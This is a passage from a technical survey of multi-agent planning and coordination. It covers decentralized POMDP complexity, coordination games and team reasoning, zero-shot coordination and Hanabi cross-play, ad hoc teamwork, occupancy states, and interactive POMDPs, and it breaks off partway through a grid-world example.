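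This does not answer the question that Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open, because they allowed only fixed policies, and a player restricted to those loses the single hill. The problem in the last row is also still at least PSPACE-hard, because a POMDP is a game against an enemy with only one action.

Practical methods for zero-sum games can also be slow in the worst case. A popular one, the double oracle algorithm, keeps a short list of policies for each player, solves the small game between the lists, and adds each player's best response to the other's solution. It often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) presents a game in which it needs exponentially many. Each player picks a number, and the player with the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly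 one. The best response to any number is the next one up, so the algorithm adds numbers one at a time until it reaches the highest, which both players pick in the only equilibrium. The players enter their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, so each extra digit adds only a few states to the model but doubles the number of rounds.

When players' rewards are neither identical nor directly opposed, an equilibrium is hard to find even in a single payoff table with no hidden information. Every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, so complexity theorists classify the problem of finding one rather than deciding whether one exists. They have shown that for a two-player table, this problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a general polynomial-time method. If the two players always receive the same reward,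 finding an equilibrium only requires finding the largest reward in the table.

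## What shared goals leave unsettled

A planner can use a shared reward table to work out what the agents should do. But the agents choose separately, and each needs a reason to expect the others to do their part, which equal rewards do not provide. Team models usually supply that reason by making four assumptions that are easy to overlook when a model is called "cooperative": a common prior, common knowledge of the shared goal, a joint policy agreed in advance, and faithful execution of that policy. Any of these can be false even when the agents want exactly the same thing.

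Agents with a common prior start from the same probabilities. If one rescuer is instead 90% sure that the victim is on the left and the other is 90% sure that the victim is on the right, the first expects a plan that sends both left to be worth 8, while the second expects it to be worth −8.

A goal is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two friendly rescuers lack common knowledge of their shared goal if the first suspects that the second takes it for a saboteur. The first then can't count on the second to act as a friend would. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) drops the broader assumption that the whole game is common knowledge.

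Agreement matters most when there are several best plans. With a penalty of −20 for splitting up, the rescuers have two best plans, both going left or both going right, and each plan averages 0. If they have not agreed on a door and each tosses a coin, they split up half the time and average −10, far worse than the −0.4 they would average by following their signals.

Faithful execution means that every agent does what the plan prescribes. Suppose the rescuers agree on the left door, but rescuer 2 enters the wrong door one time in ten. The plan's average score falls from 0 to −2. With the same error rate, a plan to follow their signals would average 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × (−13.6) = −1.72, where −13.6 is the score when one rescuer follows its signal and the other does the opposite. Following signals has the lower average when neither rescuer makes errors, but the higher one when rescuer 2's error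 rate exceeds about 6%.

### A best plan is stable, but so are some bad ones

Equal rewards do make an agreement easier to keep. Let π\* be a joint policy with the highest value, and suppose agent *i* considers switching to some other policy $\pi_i'$ while the rest keep to the plan. The result is itself a joint policy, so its value cannot exceed the highest:

$$V(\pi_i', \pi^*_{-i}) \le V(\pi^*).$$

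Since *V* is also agent *i*'s own value, the agent gains nothing by switching. The same holds for every agent, so a best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on equal rewards because an agent with a reward of its own could gain from a switch that lowers the group's value.

The converse is false. Suppose two agents each choose A or B and receive the same reward, where *M* is any positive number:

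| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | *M* | −1 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | −1 | 0 |

If both agents choose B, either one would lower the reward from 0 to −1 by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. Its reward is *M* less than that of the best joint policy, and *M* can be a million. The agents can improve the reward only by switching together.

The bad equilibrium depends on each agent firmly expecting the other to choose B. An agent that thinks its partner will choose A with probability *q* does better by choosing A if *q* is above 1/(*M* + 2), which is 1/100 when *M* is 98. But agents that have only ever seen each other choose B may think A is less likely than that.

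As Garrido-Merchán points out, a modeller can treat a team as one decision maker that picks joint actions and get the correct optimal value. But when several joint actions are optimal, this model doesn't determine which of them each agent will follow when choosing its own action.

### Why "High" is hard to justify

In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Only one outcome is best, so the players do not have to choose between equally good plans, and High seems the obvious choice.

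*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) explains why standard game theory does not give players a reason to choose High. The theory assumes that each player makes the best response to what they expect the other to do, and that this is common knowledge. If the other player will choose High with probability *q*, the expected payoff is 2*q* for High and 1 − *q* for Low, so High is better when *q* is more than 1/3. Each player therefore needs a reason to expect High from the other, but the other has a reason to choose High only if they expect the first player to choose it too. This reasoning is circular. It shows that High is the right choice if the other player chooses High, but the same is true of Low.

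Caring about each other does not help the players in Hi-Lo. Suppose each gives weight λ to their own payoff and 1 − λ to the other's. The two payoffs are always equal, so the weighted average equals the original payoff.

A player might also argue that, knowing nothing about the other's choice, they should treat High and Low as equally likely. High would then be worth 1 and Low only ½. But the other player can reason the same way and would then be certain to choose High, which contradicts the assumption of equal odds.

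John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a rule to game theory called payoff dominance, under which rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other. The rule gives the right answer in Hi-Lo without explaining why it is right, and they regarded it as a stopgap. Harsanyi later abandoned it because of Robert Aumann's argument about a different game, the Stag Hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 8. Hunting the stag is therefore worth the risk only for a hunter who is more than 7/8 sure that the other will do the same. A promise to hunt the stag doesn't help, because even a hunter who plans to hunt hares would make it, since he gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts the stag.

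The two hunters agree on the best outcome, but their rewards are not equal. In Hi-Lo, a player who intends to choose Low wants the other to choose Low too, so they have no reason to announce High. Aumann's argument therefore does not apply to a true team, whose members can believe each other if they can talk.

Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed a different answer, team reasoning. A player who reasons as a member of a team asks what would be best for "us" and then does their part in it, rather than starting by predicting what the other player will do. The pair does best if both choose High, so each chooses High. A planner in a team model makes the same calculation, but here each player makes it separately.

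The answer depends on common knowledge that both players reason this way. Bacharach also considered players who are each unsure whether the other does. Suppose each player reasons as a team member with probability ω and otherwise picks Low. If team reasoners choose High, each player averages 2ω² + (1 − ω)². If they choose Low, everyone gets 1. High is therefore better for the team only if ω is more than 2/3.

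*Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* objects that team reasoning abandons methodological individualism, the principle underlying decision theory and game theory that people choose what is best by their own preferences. Gold and Colman accept groups as agents, but they doubt that anyone can show that it is irrational not to identify with a group. They think a moral argument is more promising. Team reasoning explains why people who already think as a team choose High, but not why a player should think that way.

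### What people do

Another explanation, level-k theory, assumes that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player makes a best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes a best response to level 1, and so on. In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player expects a payoff of 1 from High and ½ from Low, so chooses High, and players at all higher levels also choose High. The argument from equal odds fails for perfectly rational players but works for players who do not expect others to reason the same way.

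Almost everyone chooses High in experiments, which fits all of these theories. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes games by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues in which team reasoning and level-k theory predict different choices. In a typical one, two players choose among five options and are paid only if they pick the same one. Four of the options pay 10 each and the fifth pays 9. None of the four stands out from the others, so players who both aim for 10 match one time in four and get 2.5 on average. Team reasoners should therefore choose the 9. A level-1 player expects the other player to choose at random, and so picks one of the tens, which has an expected payoff of 2 compared with 1.8 for the 9.

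Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the option that was best for the team. In Nottingham, players chose all five options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. Bardsley and colleagues suspected that other games in the session had influenced the players. In Amsterdam, the solutions to those games were the odd ones out, which may have led players to look for an odd one out in this game too.

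Faillo and colleagues then ran their own experiment, using games with three equilibria, two of them interchangeable. Players were more likely to choose what was best for the team if it also gave more equal payoffs. They were less likely to do so if each of the other equilibria, on its own, gave both players a higher payoff, such as 10 instead of 9. Faillo and colleagues concluded that no single theory is likely to explain how people coordinate, because different games seem to evoke different kinds of reasoning.

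Equal payoffs make coordination easier for people. Vincent Crawford and colleagues found that players with equal payoffs often coordinated on an option with a conspicuous label. When the players' preferences between the options differed even slightly, they did no better than chance. Andrea Isoni and colleagues presented similar games as tacit bargaining and found a smaller drop in coordination.

### Conventions learned in training

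Learning programs can fail at the same kind of puzzle. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match scores 1 on any of nine levers and 0.9 on the tenth. In self-play, the usual training method, one program controls both agents and improves them together. The pair settles on one of the nine levers and scores 1. But agents from different training runs have probably settled on different levers, so they will usually score nothing together. Strangers who choose at random among the nine average 0.11, but both can identify the 0.9 lever and score 0.9 by choosing it.

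Hu and colleagues designed a training method, Other-Play, that leads agents to the 0.9 lever. It uses the symmetries of a problem, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave all probabilities and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine levers is an example. Self-play maximises $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, the expected score of the two policies together. Other-Play maximises

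$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random for the partner. A policy that relies on one particular lever out of the nine will now rarely match its partner, while the relabelling never moves the tenth. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, another can do no better than to use it too, and that no other learning rule with this property pays more.

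They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The players build five stacks of cards in the right order for up to 25 points, and may give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Good players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a green hint that also means "your rightmost card is playable". Another pair could use yellow for this just as well, but if a player from each pair then played together, they would misread each other's hints.

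Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method and paired them with each other, a test known as cross-play. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with the others. In one pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable.

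Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent, which had played better with unfamiliar programs, also played better with people, at least in this small group.

Results in two-player Hanabi have since improved a lot, even with a standard learning algorithm. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used independent PPO, in which each agent repeatedly adjusts its policy towards actions that have worked well. Designers commonly add a small entropy bonus, which rewards agents for keeping their choice of action random. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus larger than usual, and after training had the agents always take their most probable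 action.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 2020 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play, 2020 | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with card prediction, 2020 | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Independent PPO, small entropy bonus, 2025 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Independent PPO, larger entropy bonus, 2025 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The two sets of rows are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 agents also differed in the size and layout of their neural networks, while the 2025 agents differed only in their random starting points. The last two rows use the same networks, and in those rows the larger bonus almost eliminates the loss.

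Forkel and colleagues proved that when the bonus is large enough, training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects all the symmetries of the problem. Roughly, the bonus smooths out the separate peaks that represent different conventions until only one remains. The proof covers exact, continuous adjustments to a table of action probabilities. An earlier version also covered noisy steps, but they withdrew that part after finding an error in it.

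The single peak may be a poor one. In a small game from Forkel and colleagues, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off without changing the reward, show Bob the pet, which subtracts 8, or end the game for a reward of 1. "On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes, so strangers should not rely on the light. Their best plan is for Alice to show the pet, which earns 10 − 8 = 2. But a bonus large enough to stop the agents from inventing a code also makes Bob's guesses unreliable, so Alice learns to end the game for 1. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make the agents compatible left them unable to learn to play well.

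In this line of work, called zero-shot coordination, agents must work together at their first meeting. The usual test pairs agents from the same program that had different random starting points, so it could miss failures that arise when different engineers implement a method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* with 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai that differed in details such as network type and learning rate. They discarded the 11 that played badly even with their own partners. Among the rest, the average score was 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the usual test, though only for Other-Play in Yokai.

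All these versions still used Other-Play. Zero-shot coordination assumes that the designers have already agreed on a learning method, even though their agents have not agreed on a plan.

### Joining a team without a plan

In ad hoc teamwork, a designer controls one agent and must make it useful to teammates built by other people, when the designers haven't agreed even on a learning method. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Michael Bowling and Peter McCracken introduced the problem in 2005, and Peter Stone and colleagues defined it formally in 2010. In the standard version, the agents share a goal but have no agreed plan. Researchers also study teammates with their own goals, as in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026).

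*Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement* (Nigam, Parikh and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, models this problem. One agent, the learner, joins teammates whose fixed policies it does not know. All the agents see the state and receive the same reward, but the teammates may not play well, since they may be people with habits or robots trained for another task.

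If the learner knew the teammates' joint policy $\pi_T$, it would have an ordinary single-agent problem. It could average over the teammates' actions $a_T$ to find the effect of its own action $a_L$:

$$\tilde{p}(s' \mid s, a_L) = \sum_{a_T} \pi_T(a_T \mid s)\; p(s' \mid s, a_L, a_T).$$

Here $p$ gives the transition probabilities of the full problem, and the learner can average the reward in the same way. But the learner does not know $\pi_T$. It can practise with some other teams, and must then join a new team without further training.

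Nigam and colleagues have the learner find a best response to each practice team and keep these policies as a library. For each policy *i*, it also learns $Q_i(s, a)$, an estimate of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. With the new team, it takes the action with the highest estimate anywhere in the library:

$$a_L = \arg\max_a \max_i Q_i(s, a).$$

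The learner can thus switch between policies in the middle of a task. In single-agent problems, this rule guarantees that the agent does at least as well as with any one policy in the library, provided that only the reward changes between practice and use and the agent re-evaluates its policies for the new reward. In ad hoc teamwork, the reward stays the same, but new teammates change the effects of the learner's actions. The estimates are then out of date, and Nigam and colleagues say that the guarantee no longer holds.

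They try to limit the damage by instead estimating the learner's own contribution, which is the team's reward minus the average reward the team would have received if the learner had acted at random. If a teammate picks up an object that earns the team 1, the learner's contribution is 0. These estimates depend less on how the practice teammates behaved.

Nigam and colleagues tested the method in simulation. In the foraging task, two agents collect red, orange and yellow objects, and the learner should collect the colours that its teammate neglects. In the predator task, three agents chase four prey, and in Overcooked, two agents cook and deliver soup. The table gives each score as a percentage of the score a learner reached after training directly with the new team.

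| Task | Switching within the library | Best single policy in the library | One policy trained with all practice teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, each policy partly useful | 95.9 | 79.6 | 74.2 |
| Foraging, each policy fully useful | 94.5 | 77.1 | 81.5 |
| Foraging, no policy useful | 69.7 | 77.1 | 81.2 |
| Predators | 86.5 | 82.3 | 81.5 |
| Overcooked | 35.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

The third row shows the effect of the missing guarantee. The new teammate left the yellow objects, which neither library policy had learned to collect, and the learner did worse by switching than it would have done with the better policy alone. Focusing on its own contribution also lowered the learner's score, which was 76.7% without that focus. In the first two rows, the focus had raised the score by 8.5 and 12.5 points. In Overcooked, the method did far better than the others but still reached only just over a third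 of the attainable score, perhaps because the steps of a recipe must happen in order.

To restore the guarantee, the learner would have to re-evaluate its policies using experience with the new team. *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) proposes training estimates that take a description of the teammates as input, and inferring that description from their behaviour during the task.

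Another kind of guarantee covers teammates who change strategy during a task. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses an online learning method that bounds how far an agent falls short of the best sequence of responses in hindsight, if that sequence changes only a limited number of times. The comparison treats the losses at each step as fixed, so it does not account for how teammates might have reacted if the agent had behaved differently.

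Other researchers try to prepare an agent for more kinds of teammates. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for comparing such methods, includes programs that generate practice teammates. One approach is to search for teammates with which the agent does much worse than it could, but this can produce teammates that sabotage the task. The ROTATE method is meant to reduce this problem by measuring the agent's shortfall in each state separately.

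A policy that works well for one newcomer may not work well for two. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three agents each choose 0 or 1 and win if exactly one of them chooses 1. The unfamiliar agents choose 1 with probability 1/3. If a designer controls one agent, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever that agent does, so training cannot favour one policy over another. If the designer controls two agents and gives both the same policy, the team's probability of winning is still at most 4/9. But if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins with probability 2/3, because it wins whenever the third agent chooses 0. The two agents need different roles, but the shared reward does not determine which agent should take which role.

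## What an agent has to know about the others

An agent without an agreed plan has to predict what the others will do. The tiger problem, a standard example in planning research, helps to explain why this is harder than predicting the rest of the world. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen. Its reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the wrong side otherwise.

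Suppose one agent plays alone and starts with no idea where the tiger is. A growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second one raises it to about 0.97. If the agent has one step left and thinks the tiger is on the left with probability *b*, opening the right door has an expected reward of 10*b* − 100(1 − *b*). This beats listening when *b* is above 0.9, so the agent needs two growls from the same side before opening a door.

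A growl from the left and a growl from the right cancel out. An agent that has heard left, right and left has the same belief as one that has heard a single growl from the left, and with equally many steps to go it should do the same thing. It can forget the growls and keep only the belief. In any single-agent problem, the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$ is

$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

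where ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

The two rescuers need to know more than where the victim is likely to be. Each has a signal that is right with probability 0.8, so if rescuer 1's signal points left, the victim is on the left with probability 0.8. The signals err independently, so rescuer 2's signal also points left with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose instead that both signals come from a single sensor and always agree. Rescuer 1's belief about the victim is still 0.8, but the best plan changes. With a penalty of −20 for splitting up, rescuers with independent signals should ignore them and score 0 on average, while rescuers with a shared sensor should follow it and score 6 on average.

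Rescuer 1 therefore needs beliefs about both the victim and what rescuer 2 has seen. Rescuer 2's choice may in turn depend on what it thinks rescuer 1 has seen, and so on. Garrido-Merchán notes that in general no finite summary of an agent's history covers all these beliefs about beliefs. Researchers mainly stop this regress either by fixing a team's joint policy in advance or by having an individual agent model the others to a limited depth.

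### A coordinator for the team

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, divide what the agents know into common information, which all of them have, and private information. They imagine a coordinator that sees only the common information. The coordinator chooses a prescription for each agent, which is a rule that gives an action for each piece of private information the agent might have. It can't choose good actions directly because these depend on what each agent knows privately. Each agent then applies its prescription to its own private information.

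Nayyar and colleagues illustrate this with two controllers that act once. Both see a common signal, each also sees a private signal, and each chooses an action. Every signal and action has two possible values. Each controller can see four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 policies, and the pair has 16² = 256 joint policies. The coordinator sees the common signal first. For each value of that signal, each controller has only 2² = 4 prescriptions, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs, or 32 across both values, instead of 256 joint policies.

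This reformulation is equivalent to the original problem because every joint policy corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected reward, and vice versa. The agents don't need an actual coordinator while they are acting. The coordinator's choices depend only on common information, so each agent can compute the same prescriptions itself, provided they all break ties the same way.

The construction also works over many steps, with agents that put some of their observations and actions into a shared memory. For example, each agent's observations might reach the others after a delay of three steps. The coordinator is then a single decision maker who does not see the state of the world or the agents' private information, which makes its problem a POMDP. It needs only the belief

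$$\Pi_t(s, p) = P(s_t = s,\; p_t = p \mid c_t),$$

where $p$ lists the private information of all the agents and $c_t$ is the common information. All the agents can compute this belief, because they all know the prescriptions. The regress stops there. Rescuer 1 has no need to ask what rescuer 2 thinks of rescuer 1's intentions, since both know the rule that each will apply.

Nayyar and colleagues contrast the coordinator approach with a method that improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. That method can get stuck at a poor equilibrium, such as both rescuers following their signals when the penalty is −20. The coordinator avoids this by changing all the agents' rules together.

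### The occupancy state

If the agents share no observations at all, the coordinator knows only the model and the rules it has already handed out. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, use this case to plan for teams whose members cannot communicate while they act. The coordinator's belief is then the occupancy state, which gives a probability to each combination of a state and a history for every agent:

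$$\xi_t(s, h) = P(s_t = s,\; h_t = h \mid b_0, \delta_0, \dots, \delta_{t-1}).$$

Here $h$ contains one history per agent, and $\delta_k$ contains the rules that the agents followed at step $k$. In the rescue problem, the occupancy state just after the signals arrive has eight entries:

| Signals of rescuers 1 and 2 | Victim left | Victim right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Left, right | 0.08 | 0.08 |
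| Right, left | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Right, right | 0.02 | 0.32 |

If the rescuers shared a sensor, the four entries for conflicting signals would be 0, and each entry for agreeing signals would be 0.4 where the sensor is right and 0.1 where it is wrong. Each rescuer's belief about the victim is the same in both tables, so two separate beliefs could not replace the eight numbers.

The coordinator can calculate the value of any pair of rules. Suppose rescuer 1 follows its signal and rescuer 2 always enters left. Both enter the victim's door with probability 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.4 and the empty left door with probability 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.1. Otherwise they split up, so the expected score is 4 − 1 + 0.5*p*. The coordinator's choices here are the rescuers' sixteen joint policies.

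The numbers grow quickly if agents gather information for longer. In a team version of the tiger problem, two agents listen separately and share one reward. It is 20 if both open the prize door, −50 if both open the tiger's and −100 if they open different doors. If one listens while the other opens a door, the team gets 9 for the prize and −101 for the tiger. If both listen, it gets −2. The table counts what the coordinator must deal with if both agents have only listened so far:

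| Times each agent has listened | Entries in the occupancy state | Rules per agent | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 32 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,561 | about 43 million |
| 4 | 512 | about 43 million | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

In one of the 6,561 pairs in the second row, each agent opens a door only if both growls it heard came from the same side. Both agents then open the prize door with probability 0.52, one opens it while the other listens with probability 0.37, and they open different doors with probability 0.03. Including the rarer cases, the expected reward for this step is about 9.2. Subtracting the total listening penalty of 4 leaves about 5.2 over three steps. An agent following this plan needs no belief about its partner, because the planner has already accounted for everything the partner might hear.

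The occupancy state turns the team's problem into a deterministic search. Once the coordinator has chosen the rules, it can calculate the next occupancy state exactly, because the probabilities cover everything that might happen. The value of any fixed plan is linear in the occupancy state, so the best achievable value is the maximum of many linear functions, as it is for a single agent that plans over its beliefs. Dibangoye and colleagues could therefore adapt an algorithm for single-agent POMDPs. They added compact representations and proved that their version finds an optimal solution in finite time. The algorithm can still take a very long time, because team planning remains NEXP-complete, and the difficulty now comes from the number of possible rules.

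Opponents can use much the same construction. In Kuhn poker, each of two players holds one of three cards and both see all the betting. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which the first player always checks with a jack or a queen, and checks two-thirds of the time with a king. An onlooker who sees a check should then assign a probability of 0.375 to the jack, 0.375 to the queen and 0.25 to the king. These probabilities, with similar ones for the other player's card, form a public belief state from which a program can search ahead, as the poker program ReBeL does. The probabilities are correct only if the onlooker knows how often the first player checks with each card. Teammates can share this information, but an opponent has good reason to keep it secret.

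### An agent that models the others

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) describes an agent that has no agreed plan with the others and may not share their goals. In its interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), when agent *i* faces one other agent *j*, the state for *i* is a pair $(s, m_j)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $m_j$ is a model of *j*.

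A model gives a probability for each action that *j* might take. Some models describe simple habits, such as choosing every action equally often. Others describe *j* as a rational agent with a type, which consists of *j*'s beliefs and a frame. The frame contains the actions and observations possible for *j*, how *j* thinks the world works, *j*'s rewards, and how *j* weighs later rewards against earlier ones. Agent *i* can thus be uncertain whether *j* is a friend, or how well *j* hears. If *j* also has beliefs about models of *i*, *i*'s beliefs are nested.

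Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents can neither see nor directly change each other's models. Agent *i* can influence what *j* believes only by doing something whose effects *j* can observe. After taking its own action and making an observation, *i* updates its belief as follows:

1. For each model of *j* that it considers possible, it works out what *j* would have done.
2. It predicts how the two actions together would have changed the physical state.
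3. It predicts what *j* might have observed and how *j* would have changed its own beliefs.
4. It gives more weight to the combinations that make its own observation likely.

In symbols, with $a = (a_i, a_j)$ for the two actions,

$$b_i'(s', m_j') \propto \sum_{s,\, m_j} b_i(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m_j)\, T(s' \mid s, a)\, Z_i(o_i \mid s', a) \sum_{o_j} Z_j(o_j \mid s', a)\, \mathbf{1}\big[m_j' = U(m_j, a_j, o_j)\big].$$

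The function $U$ gives the model of *j* after *j* has acted, observed $o_j$ and updated its beliefs. The last factor is 1 if that model is $m_j'$ and 0 otherwise. Without the other agent, the formula reduces to the single-agent update.

The third step can contain another belief update, which can contain yet another, so the calculation may never end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prevent this by limiting the nesting to a fixed number of levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the actions of others as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the others, and a level-2 agent can also consider level-1 models. A solver first solves the level-0 models as ordinary POMDPs, then uses the results to predict the others' actions when solving level 1, and works upwards. With $M$ models at each level, a level-$l$ problem requires solving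 on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about a thousand when $M = 10$ and $l = 3$.

At a fixed level, much of the single-agent theory still applies. Value iteration converges to a unique solution, and the optimal value is still the maximum of a set of linear functions of the agent's belief. The agent also does not have to choose an equilibrium, because it best responds to its own beliefs.

### Two agents and a tiger

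Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a tiger game in which each agent has the same payoffs as in the single-agent version, and neither agent's action directly affects the other's reward. But if either agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again, so earlier growls no longer indicate where it is. An agent that listens may also hear a creak from a door the other has opened. If the other agent only listened, the listening agent hears no creak with probability 0.9.

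Let agent 1 be a level-1 agent that knows everything about agent 2 except what agent 2 believes about the tiger. Suppose first that neither has any idea where the tiger is, and agent 1 knows this. Agent 1 can work out that agent 2 will listen. It listens too, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. Its new belief is:

| | Agent 2 heard a growl from the left | Agent 2 heard a growl from the right |
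|---|---|---|
| Tiger left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

Agent 1 learns about both the tiger and agent 2 from the growl. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and agent 2 probably thinks so too, because it heard a growl from the left with probability 0.745. If agent 1 hears a second growl from the left, it assigns probability 0.70 to agent 2 having heard two growls from the left, 0.26 to one from each side and 0.04 to two from the right. If one step is left, agent 1 should expect agent 2 to open the right door, listen or open the left door with those probabilities, respectively.

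Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared such a level-1 agent with one that treats the other as constant noise, opening each door with probability 0.1 and listening with probability 0.8. The level-1 agent started with no information about what the other believed. After one growl from the left and silence, with two steps remaining, it predicted that the other would open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with 0.966 and open the right door with 0.025.

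The two agents do equally well in a one-step game, where better predictions make no difference. With two steps, the level-1 agent does better because it knows the other agent will be more willing to open a door on the last step. With three, it also gains from keeping track of what the other agent has heard.

A creak can reverse agent 1's plans. Suppose agent 1 is fairly sure that the tiger is on the left, and then hears a creak. The other agent has probably opened a door, so the tiger has probably moved. The other agent has also lost its information about where the tiger is, and is likely to listen for the next two steps. Two growls from the right are now enough for agent 1 to open the left door, which it had first thought was dangerous.

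### What the cut-off costs

Seuken and Zilberstein raised several objections to using this framework for teams. An agent with a fixed level can misjudge one that reasons further than it does. Raising the level does not solve this, because an agent with no limit would have to model the other agent modelling it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledged the problem and compared the self-reference to that behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but thought agents could still come close to optimal behaviour. Seuken and Zilberstein doubted this, and conjectured that for every level there is a problem in which the agents fall arbitrarily far short of optimal.

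Another objection is that even one level allows infinitely many models, since the other agent's belief can be any probability between 0 and 1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's estimate of the computation required assumes a finite number *M* of models and does not bound how much the agent loses by leaving out the rest. Chen, Doshi and Zeng, in *Iterative Online Planning in Multiagent Settings with Limited Model Spaces*, point out that the true model may be one of those left out.

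In *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, Sonu and Doshi (2012) represent the other agent, *j*, by a finite controller, a network of nodes in which each node specifies an action and each observation leads to a next node. For any belief *j* might have, some node gives it a reasonable action, so agent *i* needs only a belief about which node *j* is in. The method alternates between improving the two agents' controllers and keeps their size fixed. It can get stuck at controllers that no single small change improves, so the predicted behaviour may still differ from the best behaviour.

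The dispute about complexity depends on whether the level is part of the input. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that with a finite horizon the problem is PSPACE-hard, and usually PSPACE-complete, as it is for one agent. Seuken and Zilberstein reply that this holds only if the level is fixed. If the level is part of the input, a level of 1,000 takes ten binary digits to write, but with two models per level the solver would face about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ POMDPs. They suggest that the problem is then probably hard for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, which contains NEXP. They call this analysis preliminary, and the dispute matters little when there are only one or two levels.

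In defence of I-POMDPs, Seuken and Zilberstein also observe that Dec-POMDPs can be solved exactly only for very small problems. Larger problems need approximations, most of which can also be arbitrarily far from the optimum. For these problems, neither framework guarantees a solution close to the optimum, so one has to compare them by experiment.

### Whether such agents become a team

Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues (2014), in *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, looked at what happens when agents that reason in levels share a goal. They begin with two agents on a grid, who each move one cell or stay put:

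| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 (agent 1) | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (agent 2) |
| 1 | 1 | 15 |

If the agents end up in different cells, each earns the number in its cell. If they meet, they earn twice the sum of their numbers, so meeting in the top right corner earns the team 2 × (10 + 10) = 40.

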